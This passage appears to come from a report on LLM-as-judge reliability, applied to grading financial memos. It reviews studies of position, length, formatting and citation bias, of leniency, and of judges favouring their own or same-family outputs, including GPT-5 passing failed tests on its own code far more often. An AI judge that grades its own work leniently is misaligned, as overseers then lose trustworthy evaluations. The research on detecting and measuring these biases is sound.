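Answer order generally mattered more on harder questions. When the order was swapped, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%. The two judges that did best on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead went from just under 4% to about 2%. Judges may rely on order when they can't tell which answer is right. If so, a judge that is consistent on easy comparisons may be less consistent on a difficult financial analysis.

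Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two judges that combined high repeat reliability (0.992 and 0.988) with a severe position bias (0.192 and 0.125). Swapping the order of the answers exposes this bias, which repeating the same question would not do.

Position bias has shrunk a great deal in the best judges since 2023. Lukassen and colleagues tested five general models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The bias may return with cheaper judges, though. In the same study, all eight of the typed decision models tested changed verdicts with the order. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models.

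### Agreement figures and rankings

*Reliability without Validity* also compared the judges' verdicts with human ones. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was about 85%, but kappa was only moderate, at about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which it puts at about one in three. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, so chance agreement can't be the whole explanation.

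The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the 85% leaves out but the kappas seem to include. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a comparison of ways to reduce judge bias, allows a rough check because it counted ties like any other verdict on a sample of MT-Bench. GPT-4o had a raw agreement of 65% and a kappa of 0.44 on that sample. In *Reliability without Validity*, its kappa was almost the same, 0.45, but its raw agreement was 83%. Roughly half of the gap therefore seems to come from leaving out ties and half from chance.

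The ranking of the judges depended heavily on the benchmark. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. One reason is that kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences decided the ranks. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench records which answer people preferred and JudgeBench records which answer is correct. The JudgeBench ranking is more relevant to checking whether operating profit rose, although the benchmark contains no financial reports.

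### Swapping the order as a remedy

Zheng and colleagues proposed a remedy for position bias. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. Otherwise the result is a tie.

Soumik tested this on five judges between April and June 2025. On MT-Bench, swapping raised all five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, whose adversarial items pair a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, swapping lowered all five judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The losses were statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

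The losses come from the scoring of ties. People had called about a quarter of the MT-Bench sample a tie, so a tie could be the right verdict there. On LLMBar it never is. Suppose that, out of 100 such pairs, a judge is right in both orders on 76, wrong in both on 10 and inconsistent on 14. Asked once, with the order chosen at random, it gets about 83 right and 17 wrong. With swapping it gets 76 right and 10 wrong, and calls 14 ties. (The counts are invented, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 83.5% to 76.0%.)

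Soumik advises against swapping for high-stakes evaluation, which makes sense if every comparison must produce a winner. But a bank that can pass the 14 ties to an analyst may well prefer to swap, because the judge then picks the wrong report 10 times instead of 17.

Swapping the order of the reports does little about the other biases. A judge biased toward bullet points will choose the bulleted report in both orders, and the consistent verdict may look like a sign of quality. In Soumik's tests, asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference for formatted text more than swapping did, but a strong preference remained.

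### Length

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items before the original ones. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

The two larger studies seem to disagree about whether length bias still exists. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), while Soumik found large effects for some judges. The 21 judges included all five of Soumik's, so the results must differ mainly because the tests did.

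*Reliability without Validity* used the MT-Bench answers unchanged, and these differ in accuracy, clarity and many other ways besides length. Soumik instead had a model expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so the correct verdict was a tie. The padding effect is the share of verdicts favouring the longer version minus the share favouring the shorter one. The table also gives Soumik's results for formatting, calculated the same way.

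| Judge | Length correlation, unaltered pairs | Padding effect | Formatting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Both results can hold if a judge uses length mainly to break ties. When one answer is clearly better, the judge picks it whatever its length, and the correlation stays near zero. When two answers have the same content, the judge chooses by length. Padding would then do little to help a poor report beat an excellent one, but it could decide between two reports that seem equally good. If the judge misses the error about profit, the wrong memo might seem as good as the correct one.

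The correlations are suspiciously low, because even an unbiased judge should favour longer answers if they tend to be better. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), an analysis tool tested on MT-Bench, showed a strong correlation between answer length and win rate for both GPT-4 and the human experts. With only 50 pairs, Soumik's −0.12 for Claude could be chance, so the study is better evidence that the effect of padding varies between judges than that Claude prefers short answers. The effect also depended on the prompt, rising from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning.

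A preference for longer answers can be justified. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. A judge should reward a longer memo if the extra sentence discloses the contract.

Padding sways stronger models less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding a fixed piece of harmless filler produced a length bias of 0.547 in a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 in MiniMax's models.

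### Formatting, confidence and citations

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study. The judges compared plain prose with a version of the same content that used headings, bullet points and bold type, and they saw the two in both orders. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, and GPT-4o had only a slight preference.

Some preference for formatting may be reasonable, since it can make a text easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Two readers are too few to settle how much of the judges' preference is reasonable. The effect was strongest for mathematics and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, which suggests that formatting would also sway judgments of financial reports.

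Zhou and colleagues also list formatting, along with length and position, among the persistent biases. When they improved the worse answer's formatting, 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 11.2% for length. The judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the evidence of a decline is much weaker for formatting bias than for position bias.

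Confident wording had less effect on strong judges, overturning 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts compared with 35.3% of GPT-3.5's. Even a small effect is a problem in finance, where an honest analyst often has to hedge. A judge with this bias would mark down "The margin pressure may be temporary, but the filing does not settle it," even though that is a better sentence than the memo's flat assertion.

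Fake references overturned 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 28.2% of GPT-3.5's. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied real citations in answers to scientific questions. They compared the preferences of researchers, who could open the cited sources, with those of four open-weight judges that saw only the text. In 12,249 comparisons, researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to prefer a response when its variety of sources was one standard deviation higher, and the judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to prefer it. These are correlations, and the statistical model controls for length and content but not for everything else that may accompany good sourcing.

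In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people clearly penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, and the judges showed no comparable penalty. When Hou and colleagues damaged the references with wrong years or scrambled titles, this lowered the judges' preference for a response by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links so that titles led to the wrong pages reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. The memo's reference to an unrelated note is the same kind of error as a swapped link. It looks normal, so a judge can detect it only by opening the filing.

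### Leniency

A lenient judge approves too much, which matters most when it grades one report at a time. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) measured this with trivia questions in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*. People agreed on the verdict more than 98% of the time, and the judges had reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of the required detail. The paper estimates that GPT-4 marked answers correct 69% of the time when it was not judging by the right criteria, and that Llama 3 70B did so 90% of the time. The memo is the sort of answer that benefits from this leniency, since most of its figures are right.

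Newer judges differ in how they treat borderline answers. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 96.5% across 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale. But on answers that came close to agreement, GPT-5.5 was lenient 0% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 100%. A long, detailed prompt cut average leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, while more reasoning effort made no difference.

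Examples in the prompt can also make a judge lenient. Zheng and colleagues had worried that worked examples might introduce new biases, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) confirms one on two sets of questions about videos. When most examples showed accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 19.5 and 29.5 points above people's. Examples skewed towards rejection had no matching effect. A bank that illustrates its grading prompt mainly with good reports could therefore approve more bad ones.

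### Why averaging removes some biases and not others

A common response to biased judges is to average several of them. Suppose judge $j$ gives a report the score

$$s_j = q + b + d_j$$

where $q$ is the report's true quality, $b$ is a bias that all the judges share and $d_j$ is the bias peculiar to that judge. The average score is $q + b + \bar{d}$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average of the individual biases. If some judges reward padding and others punish it, $\bar{d}$ will be smaller than most of the individual biases. But $b$ stays the same however many judges take part.

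The padding effects for Soumik's five judges ranged from −0.12 to +0.44 and averaged +0.18, so they partly cancelled out. The formatting effects were all positive and averaged +0.53. A panel of these five would be less swayed by padding than Llama or Gemini Pro alone, but it would still clearly favour the memo with the bold headings.

*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of research on model judges, makes a similar distinction. It describes the preference for long, authoritative-looking and well-formatted answers as common to all judges, and a judge's preference for its own answers as specific to that judge. Soumik's results suggest that the preference for long answers is only partly shared.

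Judges differ in how lenient they are, but they mostly err towards accepting wrong outputs. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges recognised correct outputs well but missed many wrong ones, and that standard voting among them was not enough to fix this. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a software agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete. *OSReward* suggests that telling judges to check explicitly for completion may help more than combining them, but leaves testing this to later work.

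## How judges treat text from their own model family

A model family is a set of related models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen models, and its members usually share much of their training. If judges prefer text from their own family, a panel with several judges from one family has a shared bias that averaging their scores does not remove.

Three effects can give a report a higher score than its quality warrants. Self-preference is extra credit for text the judge wrote. Same-family preference is extra credit for text by a related model, for example when a large Qwen model grades a small one's report. A label effect is a change in the score when the prompt states who wrote the text, even if the statement is false. Hiding the author's name prevents label effects but may leave the other two. Replacing the judge with a related model prevents self-preference but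 not same-family preference.

The studies that measured these effects used chat questions, medical advice, code and similar material, so they are better evidence of whether an effect exists than of how large it would be in financial reports.

### Better text or a biased judge

Suppose a strong model compares ten of its own memos with ten from a weak model and picks its own nine times. An expert might have made the same choices, so the 90% rate doesn't show whether the model is biased.

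Questions with checkable answers can help show whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Judges were especially likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions where they performed poorly.

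Even that may not be self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a question might approve any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being the better answer and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 points were self-preference. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers 28% and other models' wrong answers slightly more.

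Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. The remainder was still statistically significant for many judges, including most of the larger Qwen models on the exam questions. A wrong approval does a bank the same damage whether the judge lacks knowledge or favours its own text, but the remedy is a reference answer in the first case and a different judge in the second.

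### Comparing judges on the same text

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated same-family preference from quality without needing a correct answer for every question. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 general prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, and no judge graded its own text. This produced 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

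A judge's "support" for a family is the share of comparisons in which it prefers that family's answers, with a tie counting as half. Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.00. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, which left 1.380 for the other three families, an average of 0.460 each. The gap of 0.160 makes the judge look heavily biased. The same calculation for the Yi judge gives −0.004, which makes it look fair.

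But all the judges together also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The gap within a judge's ratings therefore reflects both bias and the quality of the answers. Across the four families, this gap had a correlation of 0.95 with the estimated strength of their answers.

The solution is to compare different judges' scores for the same text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while the other three judges gave them an average of 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the others gave them an average of 0.421. Both judges therefore scored their own family's answers 0.076 higher than the other judges did, even though one had appeared fair and the other biased.

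| Family | Support from own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Lift | Gap within own family's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.00 |

(The Llama lift differs from the subtraction by 0.001 because of rounding.)

Some algebra shows why this works. Write judge $j$'s support for family $c$ as

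$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how much the panel as a whole favours family $c$'s answers, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is what judge $j$ adds or takes away. For family $f$, the gap within its own judge is $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which includes the quality term. The lift is $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, because $b_f$ is the same for every judge and cancels. The factor of 4/3 appears because both measures compare one value with the average of the other three, while $b$ and $\gamma$ are deviations from the average of all four.

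The overall lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. A repeat with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave 6.6 points. The judges were very sensitive to order, and pairs with inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, which may have hidden some of the preference.

The lift could still reflect quality if a judge detects real merits in its own family's answers that other judges miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 matched the judges' data. On those 248 pairs, a statistical model gave a coefficient of 0.370 for sharing a family, which multiplies the odds of support by about 1.45. If quality explained the preference, adding the human verdict to the model should have reduced the coefficient, but it rose slightly to 0.382. This evidence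 is useful but limited, since the kappa between the two annotators was only 0.48.

Familiarity is a more likely explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word in a text, and text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable per word or part of a word as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to a statistical model with other controls, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

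This fall doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Another factor, such as a shared idea of what a good answer looks like, could make text from the judge's own family both more predictable and more highly rated. Coefficients in this kind of model can also change when a researcher adds a variable, even without a causal link. A causal test would have to vary a text's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

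All four families date from 2024. Other studies of same-family preference have mixed results. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were modestly lenient towards their own families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, but a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after subtracting both human scores and the other judges' scores. The effect seems common but not universal, and usually modest.

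### Judges and their own answers

Self-preference can be much larger in newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

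Measuring how often a judge ranks its own answers above competing ones would have given a very different impression from comparing its rankings with those of other judges. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of competing answers, but still placed them 0.73 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also placed them about second on average. That left room for a difference of only about one place, so its measured effect of 0.97 places is almost the largest possible and may understate its preference.

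Comparing raw scores is also misleading, because some judges are stricter than others. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher, so it must have marked its competitors down even more.

When Ansari and colleagues expanded the comparison to both models in each family, the effect was 1.27 places. This doesn't establish a family preference separate from self-preference, because the average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Physicians also hadn't finished checking the answers, so a judge may sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher.

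Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. A model's bias was how often it chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

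Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.307. It was the most biased towards itself, even though it was also the best at recognising better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.229, so it tended to choose other models' answers.

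These figures come from comparisons within one judge, so they depend on the paired answers being equal in quality. The scores from the two models that rated the answers had a correlation of only 0.66. If those models underrated LongCat's answers, LongCat would appear to favour itself even if it judged them accurately. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate self-preference from family preference.

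One study reduced judges' bias toward their own answers by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority verdict. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly preferred their own answers.

A detailed rubric does not remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria, the format that many finance benchmarks use. On coding problems, each criterion was a test that the code either passed or failed, and the judge had to say which without running it. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times more likely to pass a failed test when the code was its own than when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 writes good code, so its few errors may be harder to spot. When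 Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio was lower but still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, and zero in the easiest band.

On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models from five families did, after an adjustment for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher, while the Llama judges did not clearly favour themselves. Self-preference was greater on negative criteria. The memo's rubric includes a negative criterion, a penalty for claiming that operating profit rose, and a judge that wrote the memo might be more likely to let that claim pass.

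### Labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of labels alone by using material without a recognisable writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, such as an event or a character, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale.

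Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This apparent self-preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. That analysis also excluded two judges whose scores barely varied (at least 81% fell on two adjacent points of the scale). When the researchers kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them, they found no significant overall preference.

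They then took selections that a judge had scored about equally and labeled each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. The actual source of the selection had no significant effect. Six of the ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label than with no label, and lower with the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 clearly showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease.

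The effect was smaller in full research proposals. An "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

Model names seem to have a different effect. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A judge may not recognise its own product name, or may try to avoid seeming partial, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A bank should still remove both kinds of label, particularly when a model revises its own draft and the prompt calls it "your previous answer". But most of the self-preference in the medical study was present without any names.

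### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also favour a model outside its family if the two tend to make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity with multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA ($\kappa_p$), has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it sets the expected agreement to that of two independent models with the same accuracies, because two accurate models often agree just by being right.

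Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Both will be wrong on 4%, and on a quarter of those they will pick the same one of the four wrong options. The expected agreement is therefore 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, the measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{0.79 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} = 0.40$$

Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

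Goel and colleagues then had nine judges grade 39 models' open-ended answers to 8,707 hard exam questions, without giving the judges reference answers. On average, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the models it graded. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models both resemble good judges and deserve high scores. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for each.

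For example, Qwen 2.5 72B scored Qwen 2.5 7B above Llama 3.1 70B, the stronger model. It marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

A plausible reason is that, without a reference answer, a wrong answer looks right to a judge that makes the same mistake. The study can't establish this, because it only observed existing models and did not vary their similarity. Another reason might be that similar models favor the same style.

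The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy. The study tested open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for today's best models or for long reports.

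### When the panel resembles the writer

Suppose a bank uses a GPT model to write its research, then has two GPT models and a Claude model compare it with reports from elsewhere. The average lift in *Who Judges Matters* gives a rough estimate of the effect. If two reports are equally good and the Claude judge picks the bank's half the time, each GPT judge would pick it 56.7% of the time, and the panel's average support for it would be 54.5%. In general, if $m$ of $n$ judges belong to the writing model's family, the average rises by $m/n$ of the lift, so one GPT judge in a panel of five would raise it by only 1.3 points.

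A majority vote would be worse for this bank. If the judges decide independently, the panel picks the bank's report 56.7% of the time, the same rate as a single GPT judge. The two GPT judges outvote Claude when they agree, and when they split, Claude's deciding vote is equally likely to go either way.

A few extra points won't make up for a bad report's flaws, but they can decide a close comparison. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a panel balanced across families and one judge that shared a family with a candidate. Some of those differences probably came from other traits of the judges, such as their sensitivity to order. If GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference were as strong in finance as it is in medicine, the distortion could be much larger than in these figures.

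A high score from such a panel therefore partly reflects how much the report resembles what its judges would have written. This matters most for claims such as "the pressure on margins is temporary", where the judges have no calculation to check and may rate reasoning from their own model family highly because it is familiar. It can also affect factual claims. If the model that wrote the report assumed that operating profit rose because revenue did, a judge from the same family may make the same assumption.

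Adding another judge from the same family is a weak safeguard. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges with misleading cues, such as a stated user preference, and found that a second checker from the same family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to those cues. A more varied panel helps more. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference on instruction-following tasks but did not eliminate it.

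The bank can test its own panel by having judges from inside and outside the writer's family grade the same reports, including some by other models. If the GPT judges score every report higher than the other judges do, they are lenient. If they score only GPT reports higher, they may be favouring their own family or responding to merits that the other judges miss. An expert who does not know who wrote the reports can help decide between these explanations.

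## What it shows when one model repeats its answer

A bank without a varied panel can ask one model the same question several times. If nine runs out of ten conclude that the example company's margin pressure is temporary, the conclusion is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. It may still be wrong, because whatever misleads the model in one run may mislead it in all of them.

### What repetition averages away

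A language model writes by drawing each word, or part of a word, from a set of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. Two runs with the same prompt can therefore diverge early and reach different conclusions. In repeated sampling, a researcher runs the prompt several times in separate sessions and takes the most common answer, or the average if the answer is a number.

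For scores, a small addition to the earlier equation shows what this achieves. Judge $j$'s score for a report in run $r$ is

$$s_{jr} = q + b + d_j + e_{jr}$$

where $e_{jr}$ is the random variation of one run and the other terms are, as before, the report's quality, the shared bias and the judge's own bias. The average of $n$ runs is $q + b + d_j + \bar{e}_j$. If the runs are independent, the typical size of $\bar{e}_j$ shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Both biases stay exactly as they were, so a judge that favours whichever report comes first will keep favouring it.

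When a model answers a yes-or-no question repeatedly, taking the majority answer strengthens whatever the model already tends to say. Suppose that in 80% of runs, a model reads the example company's filing and correctly says that operating profit fell. The majority of 11 independent runs would be right about 99% of the time. Now suppose the model tends to assume that profit rises with revenue, and is right in only 30% of runs. The majority of 11 would be right about 8% of the time, so voting makes this model less accurate. A user who sees only the votes can't tell the two cases apart, because in both cases most runs give the same answer as each other.

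### Grouping prose by meaning

Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number. Two paragraphs about margins may use different words for the same view, or similar words for opposite views. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised model can check. The spread of answers over the groups is then

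$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of runs in group $k$. (The original method can also weight answers by the probabilities the model gave them. This simpler version needs only the text.)

Suppose eight of ten runs say, in various words, that the margin pressure is temporary, and two say that it will last. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

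A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. The entropy of ten runs would be 0 nats if all the answers had the same meaning, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

A strict check for grouping answers can make the model look uncertain when its answers differ only in how much detail they give. "Revenue grew 15% to 460 million" implies "revenue grew 15%", but the reverse is not true, so the check puts the two in different groups. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the year a television service launched and others gave the full date, and the method treated these as a disagreement.

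Long texts raise another problem, because a second run may discuss different topics. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. They calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the questions to get an uncertainty score for each claim. For the memo, the claim "operating profit rose" would become the question "did operating profit rise or fall?", which the model would have to answer again. No question would cover the missing contract, because the memo makes no claim about it.

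For shorter answers, Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, mostly trivia, science and arithmetic. With this method, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When entropy was based on exact wording, the figure was about 69%.

The method is meant to catch arbitrary errors, such as when a model names one protein as a drug's target in some runs and a similar protein in others. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help with systematic errors. If a model wrongly reports in all ten runs that operating profit rose, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten answers were right. Low entropy is therefore less reassuring when more of a model's errors repeat across runs.

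### How often a repeated answer is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this outside finance. Fifty-three graduate students gave exam questions to three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 times per question, which produced 265,000 answers. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the rest from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 runs that gave the most common answer, and checked whether that answer was correct.

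Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but only at 0.20 to 0.59. The strongest model, GPT-4.1, repeated its answers the most, and its agreement was the least informative about correctness. At least 80% of its runs gave the same answer on 77% of the science questions, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Its error rate over all the science questions was 52%, so keeping only the high-agreement answers barely reduced the error rate.

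GPT-4.1 mini did better when students asked it to reason step by step. Its answers reached 80% agreement in 59% of cases. It was wrong in 28% of those cases, compared with 42% of all cases. Agreement is more useful when a model sometimes disagrees with itself, because the disagreements help identify some of the questions it can't answer.

Many of GPT-4.1's errors were stable. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 repeated a wrong answer with high agreement for every student who tested it, even though the students wrote their own prompts. Some of these errors may come from faults in the questions, since Ding found that a minority of them seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

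Part of the agreement also depended on the order of the answer options. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions and ran the questions again. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. For the rest, an answer that had looked stable changed with the order of the options, and running the original prompt another 50 times would not have revealed this.

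The 48% should not be applied to current models or to financial reports. The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025 and, unlike many newer models, do not reason at length before they answer. Exam questions also have a single short answer, unlike financial reports. Ding ran a small check on 48 science questions, with ten runs of each Claude model. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20%, although Opus repeated its answers more consistently. For current models and financial reports too, agreement may well be weak evidence that an answer is correct once a model repeats its answers on nearly every question.

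Agreement was more useful for saving money. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the runs had reached a consensus took 60% fewer runs for the same error rate. The rule worked because extra runs seldom changed the majority answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Why wrong answers repeat

Dozens of independent runs can agree on a wrong answer if the model is more likely to pick that answer than any other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains the agreement in Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of picking the right option, a 70% chance of picking one particular wrong option and a 5% chance for each of the other two. Fifty independent runs will produce about 35 votes for the same wrong option.

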